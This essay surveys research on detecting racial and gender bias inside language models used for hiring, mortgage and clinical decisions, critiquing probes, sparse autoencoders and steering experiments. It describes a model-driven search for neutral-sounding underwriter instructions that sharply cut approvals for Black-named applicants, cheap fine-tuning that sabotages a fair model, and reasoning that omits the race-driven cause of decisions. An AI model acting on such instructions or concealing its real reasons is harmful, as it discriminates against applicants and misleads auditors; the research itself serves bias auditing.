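An auditor can send a hiring model thousands of résumés and still miss the kind it treats unfairly. Inspecting the model's activations might expose the problem earlier, or explain a disparity the auditor has already found. But the claim that race is "in" the model's internals can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### Present, influential or in use

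If a probe can predict an applicant's race from the hiring model's activations, that is weak evidence of bias. The name on the résumé can already indicate race, so the probe could succeed even if the model only passed the name from layer to layer.

She might also change the part of the activations that the probe reads and find that the model's answer changes. This would prove that later layers respond to whatever she changed, but they may not do so in normal operation, since she can push an activation to values that no real résumé would produce.

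Applicants are most affected by whether race drives the model's output in ordinary use. To test this, the researcher can start with a gap in the model's decisions between racial groups, neutralise the difference in activations that real résumés produce, and see whether the gap closes. She can't run this test in its simple form on the model from the running example because its decisions show no gap.

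How well a probe can read information from a model's activations can differ from how much those activations affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read which broader category a word belonged to in all four language models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried this information often had little effect on the model's predictions.

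Studying a probe more closely is no substitute for intervening on the model's internals. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe and found that the features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones the model uses.

### Hiring bias that simple tests miss

Karvonen and Marks come closest to showing that race influences language models' ordinary hiring decisions. They first tested the models' outputs, using 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns suggesting different races and genders, then asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and they averaged the results across four wordings of this instruction.

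The researchers first tested four open models with a bare prompt and found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 points.

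Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted when they deleted it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, reports smaller gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 points in the same direction, with only one model favouring white-coded names.

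None of this appeared in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. One résumé described a military IT specialist with about twenty years' experience and an engineering degree. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations complained that the experience was all military and that the résumé could look more polished, but Claude treated these as minor concerns for Williams and as reasons to keep Baker out of the top tier. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

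### Editing out race and gender

The researchers then tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. They recorded activations on a separate set of invented scenarios, in which the people differed by race or gender, and averaged them for each group. Call the two averages at one layer *m*₁ and *m*₂, and let *s* be the standard deviation of each entry. The difference between the groups is

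*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ *s*

where the division is entry by entry, so that a few highly variable entries don't dominate. (A tiny constant added to *s* prevents division by zero.) Shrinking *d* to length 1 gives the direction *u*.

To find how far any activation *v* lies along this direction, one multiplies the matching entries of *v* and *u* and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as *v*·*u*. The midpoint between the groups is

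*b* = ½(*m*₁·*u* + *m*₂·*u*)

and the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose the group averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when normalized to length 1. Scaling by the standard deviation makes no difference here, because the second entry is zero either way. The averages lie at 2 and 0 along this direction, so the midpoint is 1. An applicant whose activation is (1.8, 3) lies 0.8 beyond the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from the first entry and leaves (1, 3). An applicant at (0.3, 3) also ends up at (1, 3). Later layers therefore receive the same first entry for both applicants, while the second entry, which might carry information about their experience, is unchanged.

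Researchers call this affine concept editing. A simpler method sets the value along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint. That would do little harm in the example, but if the averages had been 12 and 10, zero would be far from the model's normal values. Karvonen and Marks found that the simpler method badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large.

The researchers applied the edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés without names, to which the researchers had added membership in a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, but the researchers had derived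 the edit from different material, in which no college distinguished the groups, so its success suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

This is good evidence that race-related information drove the decisions in ordinary use. The gap existed before anyone changed the activations, and it closed when the researchers neutralised a difference that the résumés had produced. The result doesn't prove that the direction represents only race. The table shows what else changed, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompts.

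| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Closing gaps of at most 12 points should not raise average acceptance by 13.5 points, even if every applicant rose to the level of the most favoured group. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed, which an employer would want to know before using it.

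The researchers also tried to predict from models' internals which ones would become biased under realistic prompts, which would be more useful to an auditor. Models in which race and gender features had more influence on the yes-or-no answer seemed to show more bias later. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, so they were right to draw no firm conclusion.

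### Race features in clinical models

To compute a direction from group averages, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding directions without doing so. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation *x* as a sum of directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Training pushes nearly all the *z* values to zero for any given token, so only a few directions contribute. Each direction is a feature, and its *z* value is how active the feature is. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so another language model usually reads the passages where a feature is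 most active and writes a description.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They found that the published descriptions of the SAE features were unreliable for medical text. One feature, labeled as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs, was active in hospital notes about replacing heart valves.

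They then looked for the features that best predicted whether a discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature for references to African Americans. When a summary about a Black patient was compared with one about a white patient, this feature was more active for the Black patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger. Some of the text that activated it was medically unsurprising, such as mentions of high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black women. But it also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

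Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature could affect answers by increasing its activity while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Doing the same with a feature for white people changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The prompt made the models state the patient's race first, yet none of their explanations mentioned race as a reason.

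Those numbers are startling, but they measure what the feature can do when researchers manipulate it. The researchers chose the strength of the manipulation by trying a range of strengths on 100 other cases and comparing the share of yes answers with how natural the text remained. Results at a strength chosen that way are little evidence of how much the feature matters when a doctor submits an ordinary note.

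Deleting the feature is a better guide to that, but the results were mixed. When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and deleting the feature reduced it to 46%. Deletion did much worse on realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and assessed the risk of a condition or decided whether to give pain medication. Changing only the patient's stated race changed how strongly the models leaned towards yes. Deleting seven race-related features in the smaller model, or nine in the larger, barely affected this difference, and had no effect in three of five tests. In the test with the largest racial gap, on uterine fibroids, it reduced the gap from 0.51 to about 0.46 on the models' internal scale. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked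 better in most of the tests, though it overcorrected in the one on cocaine.

Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, had found that instructions failed and an internal edit succeeded. The results may differ because Karvonen and Marks edited every layer along a direction built to separate the groups, while Ahsan and Wallace deleted a handful of features in one layer, or in five at most. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when a model processes realistic notes, it represents race across many of its parts and mixes it with clinical concepts. If so, deleting enough to remove the bias might also remove medical knowledge.

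### Following cues to race and ethnicity

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. It examines three open models, from American, French and Chinese developers, and compares direct statements of race in clinical notes with indirect cues such as needing a Russian interpreter. Probes for direct statements picked out words such as "Asian" or "African", while probes for indirect cues picked out countries and regions. The two sets of probes led to neurons that overlapped only partly.

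The researchers then asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues. Llama-3.1-8B called 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the neurons linked to direct statements had more effect on these mistakes than reversing those linked to indirect cues for Asian patients. The indirect-cue neurons had looked like the cause because they were highly active during the mistakes, more so than the direct-statement neurons. After a moderate reversal of the direct-statement neurons, Llama answered correctly in about 80% of the cases it had previously got wrong.

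Hu and colleagues chose these neurons partly because they promote words such as "Asian", so it isn't surprising that a model stopped answering "Asian" when the neurons were reversed. The prompt offered only two other options, and the correct one was "White" in all these cases. The experiment shows that the neurons influence which race the model names, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether they also affect a diagnosis or a treatment.

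A model can have an internal representation of race without being biased. A model that reads hospital notes, for example, needs to understand the word "Black" when a doctor writes it. Whether the model is biased depends on when it uses that information and for what purpose.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested so many spots that some seemed to respond by chance, and they had deliberately left out the standard correction for this.

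*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on model internals has a similar problem. Its equivalent of the fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a random version of BERT, an early language model, and trained a simple probe on its activations. The probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so the probe, rather than the network, can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews.

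The obvious control is to repeat the analysis on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If a researcher tests *B* random networks and *k* of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If 5 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 6 ÷ 101, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to meet that threshold if none matches.

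The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for whether a review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but did not significantly beat the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places on a map beat the random networks in the later layers of a different model, even though much of that information was already available in the numbers for the place names. So some probes do pass the control. Anyone probing for race on résumés with names badly needs this control, because it separates what a network has computed from what was already in the text.

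Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on comparable tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with random weights and found that the features often scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Features from the random models tended to respond to single words and, unlike those from trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

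In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing features changes the model's output in the intended way. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed the rare ones, so a search for an unusual bias using this method could miss it.

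The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these values, and in one case the runs shared just 30% of their features. They recommend treating a set of features as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

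### Interventions can mislead too

Changing a model's internals avoids many of these problems, but not all. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output correct, so someone who tried each in turn might conclude that neither matters. Someone looking for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour could pick A or B with equal justification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show that even a perfect fit to the behaviour, together with a preference for simple explanations, may not single out one explanation. Here, setting A or B to 1 when the input is 0 reveals that both are connected to the output, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

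A hiring model could pick up race from a name by one route and from a college by another. Deleting one route might then leave the model's decisions unchanged, even if race affects every one of them. The features Ahsan and Wallace deleted in the clinical study might also have mattered, with other features compensating for their loss.

A different problem arises when researchers claim that a network follows a particular step-by-step procedure. They test this by matching the network's activations to the steps, changing an activation, and checking that the output changes as the procedure predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any procedure if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Language models with random weights got a perfect score on this test for a grammatical task they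 could not do. The test is therefore informative only if researchers limit how complicated the matching can be. An edit along one fixed direction, like Karvonen and Marks', is about as simple as these methods get, so the objection barely applies to it.

The *Dead Salmons* paper recommends that researchers state exactly what they are trying to explain and which kinds of explanation they considered. It also recommends that they compare their results with suitable controls, such as random networks, shuffled labels or partly trained versions of the model, report how much the results vary with the data and settings, and report all explanations that fit equally well. These practices would be routine in medicine, and most require little extra work.

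### Nobody has agreed how to check this work

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

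Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for reviewing such claims. Their early examples pair common mistakes with checks. If researchers might have picked favourable cases, a reviewer should ask for results on random samples or complete datasets, including failures. If a feature supposedly represents a concept, the reviewer should check how often the concept appears without activating the feature. They also propose an online platform where people can post replications, criticisms and negative results that would not fill a paper, and a way to trace each claim back to the experiments it depends on.

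They don't want reviewers to treat the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and they say nobody should rely on the system until people have tested and refined it. Barez and colleagues also propose a framework for evaluating claims about internals, and list false confidence from partial or wrong explanations as one of the field's risks. Auditors who report that a model's internals are biased or unbiased currently have no generally accepted standard to meet.

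### Which findings survive?

Karvonen and Marks' main result holds up well. They derived their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés, so they could not have fitted the edit to the cases it was meant to fix. They measured success by the models' decisions, and a random network makes no sensible hiring decisions for an edit to equalise. They also reported side effects. Another edit might have worked equally well, so they have not identified a single place where the models represent race, but an employer who wants fair decisions doesn't need that. Repeating the edit along random directions would be a useful check, because it would show whether any disturbance of that size narrows the gap.

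The belligerence experiment supports the narrower claim that the models contain an association between Black patients and violence, and that amplifying it can change their answers. How often the association changes answers in practice is unknown. Descriptions of individual features are best treated as leads, especially when they come from general text and the model is used in a hospital. A probe that can detect race is also best treated as a lead, provided it does clearly better than the same probe on a random network.

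Negative findings are the least reliable. An autoencoder may have no feature for the bias, a simple direction may miss information stored in a more complicated way, and deleting one route may leave another intact. If the engineer in the hiring example had searched the model and found no sign that it rated applicants differently by race, the company would have learned mainly that her methods had not detected a difference.

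## What does it mean when outputs are fair but internals are not?

The hiring model passes Black and white applicants at about the same rate, but its internal estimate of their competence changes with their race. Two studies from 2026 looked for this combination in real models. One found that mortgage decisions were even across races while internal states differed by race. The other found internal differences when models answered career questions, but its evidence about hiring is much weaker than its main text suggests.

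### Even approvals, uneven activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Google's Gemma-3 12B act as a mortgage underwriter. They invented 1,500 applications, each with a credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county, and submitted each one twice, once under a typically white name and once under a typically Black name. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different answers, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. With so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points is unlikely.

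The researchers then compared the model's average activations for the two sets of names. The difference between the averages grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe this as the model amplifying a racial signal and suppressing it at the end. But activations as a whole also get larger. The difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it seems only to have grown in proportion to them.

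To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations for 100 pairs of applications.

| Applications | Pushed towards | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 approved, white names | Black average | Nearly all, at the strongest setting in layers 18 to 24 |
| 31 approved, Black names | White average | Few |
| 68 denied, white names | Black average | Few |
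| 69 denied, Black names | White average | Few |

They conclude that the latent bias is asymmetric. A strong enough Black-name signal could change a mortgage approval to a denial, but a white-name signal could hardly ever change a denial to an approval.

The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. If pushing towards the Black average favours denial and pushing towards the white average favours approval, the two middle rows are unsurprising, because they show applications pushed towards the decision they already had. Only the last row needs explaining. The model's approval rate began to rise only at credit scores of about 600, so many of the denied applications may have been too far from approval for any push to change the decision. Comparing applications equally close to the borderline would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

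The researchers repeated the tests on two other models, which also made even decisions. Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite asymmetry, with steering mostly reversing decisions on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, Llama put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering had damaged the model rather than changed how it assessed the applicant.

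### Who gets the expert's answer?

Fuentes and Mueller used their competence direction on three smaller models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. They asked the models 2,000 career questions from 20 occupations and added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They measured how far the activations lay along the competence direction and how hard the answer was to read. They expected a model to write more complex answers for someone it represented as an expert. Pushing the activations along the direction raised the reading level, and the scores were higher for adults than for children.

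The competence scores also varied with race, gender and income, but they did not follow one familiar stereotype. In Gemma-2 2B, scores were higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2 9B, they were high for Black and Hispanic women and considerably lower for white men. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender, but they changed with income in all three models, so the income bias was visible in the outputs too. When users also stated a relevant occupation, the differences between groups generally shrank, although in Gemma-2 9B they often grew.

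For the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller used the 111 résumés from Karvonen and Marks' study. Pushing Gemma-2 2B's activations along the competence direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 24.8%. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller write in the main text that the internal signals did differ between groups, but their appendix reports no significant differences. The experiment therefore shows that activation along the competence direction can change hiring decisions, but it doesn't provide good evidence that an applicant's race or gender changes that activation.

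The evidence that the hiring decisions were fair is also thin. For Gemma-2 2B, each group's hiring rate had a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Every group had the same 111 résumés, so comparing the decisions résumé by résumé would have been much more sensitive. One reason to try this is that, in that model, men's average competence score exceeded women's by more than half the gap between accepted and rejected applicants. That difference may be noise, but a study with these margins could easily miss a modest bias in either the scores or the decisions.

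The applicants Llama-3 8B rejected often had higher competence scores than those it accepted, so the "competence" direction may measure something other than competence when that model reads résumés.

### Disposition, harmless information or artefact?

A latent bias could be a disposition, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The model would treat people equally now but stop doing so under some realistic new condition. The internal difference could also be harmless information that the model picks up from a name and then ignores. Or researchers might create the apparent bias themselves by pushing activations to values that no real application would produce. Both studies favour the disposition reading.

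The size of the push helps to separate these readings. Adding the average racial difference once would turn a typical white-name activation into a typical Black-name one. Changing the name on the application does roughly the same thing naturally, and across 1,500 pairs it had almost no net effect on approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann used pushes of at least five times the average difference. The push that reversed nearly all the white-name approvals was 40 times the difference, or about 40% of the size of the activation itself. No change of name would do that. (Fuentes and Mueller's pushes in the career questions were five to ten times the difference between expert and beginner sentences, so they have a milder form of the same problem.)

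A good control would push the activations equally far in random directions and count the reversals. Tripathy and Buckmann instead used differences between two sets of names from the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. But these differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same factors gave a weaker push. The experiment needs repeating with pushes of equal size. Tripathy and Buckmann also emphasise that the racial difference from layer 46 reversed every white-name approval when they inserted it at layer 24 at only ten times its natural size. But the difference is much larger at layer 46 than at layer 24, so it may have worked better because of its size.

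Still, crude disruption can't explain all the reversals. Pushing approved Black-name applications in the opposite direction left most of the approvals in place. If any large disturbance made the model deny mortgages, those approvals should have become denials too.

The most direct test of a disposition is to change the conditions without altering the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, search for instructions to the underwriter that would reduce approvals for Black names without openly asking for racial bias. They ran the search four times and tested the best instruction from each run on 500 new pairs.

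| What the instruction emphasised | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Fit between name and location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| The familiar look of a low-risk borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

This is better evidence for a disposition than the steering is. The two largest gaps are easy to explain, because those instructions told the model to consider the applicant's name. The instruction about professional pedigree is more worrying. It did not mention names, a bank might write something like it, and with it the model approved Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. A bank is unlikely to choose the worst wording by accident, but if it did, it would have no reason to recognise the wording as bad.

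The researchers also trained the model to deny applicants with Black names, adjusting only 5,888 numbers at a cost of less than a dollar. This is an alarming security risk, since someone could sabotage a fair model this cheaply. But the result is weak evidence of a latent bias, because the model can tell the names apart and one could presumably train it just as easily to reject everyone whose name begins with M.

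Karvonen and Marks' hiring study is a more natural example of a disposition, because ordinary details about the employer were enough to bring out racial gaps. But those gaps favoured Black candidates, so an auditor who assumed the model was hiding a traditional prejudice would have looked for bias in the wrong direction.

### What happens after debiasing?

Older work provides a cleaner test of whether a bias can return. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained a language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They measured the correlation between the share of women in a profession and how much more reliably the model recognised women than men in it. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training. It fell to 0.32 when they trained on equal numbers of men and women in each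 profession, but a probe could still extract gender from the activations almost as easily as before. When they then retrained only the final layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

The layers below had kept the information that a new final layer needed to become biased. This matters because companies often adapt an existing model to a new task. But the bias did not always return so fully. In a task about working out whom a pronoun referred to, adding gender-swapped examples to the training data reduced the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences from 6.63 points to 2.30. Retraining the final layer raised the gap to 3.67, so most of the improvement survived.

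Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, found a similar pattern in three open chat models. They gave the models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation made the friend a man or a woman. Training on more than 12,000 examples reduced stereotyping in the continuations but left gender associations in the activations. The stereotypes came back when the researchers asked the models to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time". A historian would also give a stereotyped answer to that request, so this result shows that the models retain information about the stereotypes, but not that they apply them to people today. The more useful result is that improvements on structured tests did not always carry over to story writing, where the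 prompts did not ask for 1950s gender roles.

Refusals can also hide associations. *Silenced Biases* (2025) points out that many bias tests count a refusal as an acceptable answer. A model that declines to say which of two people is the criminal will pass, even if it would consistently choose the same group if it answered. This may not matter much for a chatbot that always refuses, but it may matter more for a hiring model, which has to give an answer.

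Activations can also affect people without first becoming words. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. For occupations such as florist and nurse, the internals leaned female, but some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. Developers increasingly use such models' activations directly for image search, ranking and automated screening. If an employer ranked applicants by comparing the activations a model produces for them with those it produces for the employer's best employees, even-handed yes-or-no answers from the model would not protect applicants from bias in those activations.

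So it is hard to give one verdict on latent bias. The Gemma-3 mortgage model contains information about names that can affect its decisions under some instructions, but under the plain instruction that information does not affect them on average. The steering experiment does not show how much danger there is under conditions between these two. The differences in competence scores that Fuentes and Mueller found appear without steering, so steering did not create them, but whether they would ever harm a user is still unknown.

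### Can a model know someone's race without being biased?

The harmless-information reading can be right only if a model can recognise a person's group without drawing stereotyped conclusions from it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether the two can be separated. They asked Gemma-2 9B to match names with races and genders, which requires real knowledge about names. They also asked it to match professions with races and genders, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. Then they switched off the sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced its answers about names and repeated both tasks.

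Switching off the features for race reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and accuracy on names by only 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotyping and recognition are independent.

The percentages need some translation. The researchers measured stereotyping by how far the model's answers were from an even split, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

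*D* = Σ *p* log(*p* ÷ *r*)

where *p* is the share of answers that name a group, *r* is that group's share in an even split, and the sum runs over the groups. If the model calls 90% of engineers men, a 6.1% reduction in *D* is equivalent to bringing that down to about 89%. If it gives 70% of the jobs in some profession to one race and 10% to each of three others, a 34.2% reduction brings the 70% down to about 61%. So the edit for race made a real difference, while the one for gender did very little.

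"Independent" also seems too strong, and the paper elsewhere calls race bias "deeply entangled" with recognition. Other ways of choosing which features to switch off did much worse. One cut accuracy in matching names to races by 14.5% with little reduction in bias, and another increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%. The method that worked best for race made stereotypes about the level of education each profession needs 75.5% worse. A model can lose some of its stereotypes and still identify which names are common in which groups, but nobody has yet shown that it can lose all of them.

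Removing the knowledge altogether might not help. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the original Llama 3 70B with the version trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers had each version describe its own activations for the words "black" and "white" in ambiguous contexts, and the assistant produced 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race. The paper argues that this made implicit bias worse, because a model that doesn't detect that race is involved won't take care to avoid bias. If that is right, certifying models by the absence of racial information could mean approving more biased ones.

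### Do internal scores predict behaviour?

Researchers were arguing about this before chatbots, when many language systems used word embeddings. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The standard measure of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), scores a word by subtracting its average similarity to female words from its average similarity to male words. If "programmer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, it scores 0.2. If "nurse" has averages of 0.2 and 0.5, it scores −0.3. The test adds up the scores for a set of words like "programmer" and subtracts the total for a set like "nurse". The larger the result, the more strongly the embeddings associate the first set with men and the second with women.

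Many researchers tried to make systems fairer by lowering their embeddings' WEAT scores. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether this worked. They made embeddings more or less biased, used them in systems that resolved pronouns or detected hate speech, and compared the WEAT scores with the bias in the systems' behaviour across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish. The correlation was moderately positive in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most. The researchers advised measuring bias in the application itself.

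Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected a simpler problem, which was that an embedding could easily be biased about the subject of one test and not the other. Some of the WEAT word lists concerned boys and maths, while the pronoun test concerned men and certain jobs. They therefore took the word lists from the application tests and tried again with 45 embeddings. The correlation with bias in the pronoun task rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new ones. For hate speech, even the matched lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful.

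Despite the high correlation, WEAT was not a safe substitute for testing. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun systems did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao also caution that their results do not apply directly to large language models.

Some later results for such models are similar. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between gender stereotypes in the internals and outputs of LLaMA-2 7B Chat, and a weaker one in the older model BERT. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a consistent association when they took both measurements from identical prompts. Internal scores seem able to predict behaviour fairly well when both concern the same association and the task depends on it directly. But debiasing can remove this relationship by changing the outputs while leaving much of the internals as they were, as happened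 in Bouchouchi and colleagues' experiment. An auditor who relied on the correlation from ordinary models would overestimate how much a debiased model stereotypes, at least until someone found a prompt that brought the stereotypes back.

An internal bias score also may not show how a system affects people. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) gives the example of a program that filters CVs. The harm is obvious if the program picks out qualified men more reliably than qualified women, but the consequences are unclear if its embeddings place male names closer than female names to the word "career". About a third of the papers it reviewed reported only internal measures of this sort.

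### Is this like implicit bias in people?

WEAT uses word lists from a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test. In one version, people press one key for Black faces and unpleasant words and another for white faces and pleasant words, and then the pairings switch. Someone who is slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words gets a score that psychologists interpret as an implicit preference for white people. Many people who get such a score sincerely say they have no preference. They seem a lot like a model with fair outputs and uneven internals.

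Psychologists have long disputed whether implicit scores predict conduct. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination and found a correlation of roughly 0.15, which meant the scores predicted no better than asking people about their attitudes. These correlations account for about 7% and 2% of the variation in conduct, respectively. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 500 studies that had tried to change people's implicit scores and found little sign that changing the scores changed what people did.

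This history is a reasonable warning against treating an internal score as a forecast of discrimination, but the comparison with AI systems fails in several ways. The human test measures how quickly people press keys, so it is a kind of output test, closer to asking a model to pair words than to reading its activations. Researchers also can't remove an association from a person's mind to see whether that person hires differently. Karvonen and Marks did the equivalent with their models, and the gaps in hiring closed, which is much stronger evidence of cause than any correlation.

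The human figures also describe differences among many people who decide separately. A biased recruiter affects only the applicants she reviews, and the recruiter at the next company may have the opposite bias. But thousands of employers can use the same model with similar instructions. If a change in those instructions caused a latent bias to produce a small gap in interviews, the same applicants could lose out at all of those employers.

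## Can outward tests rule out a hidden loyalty?

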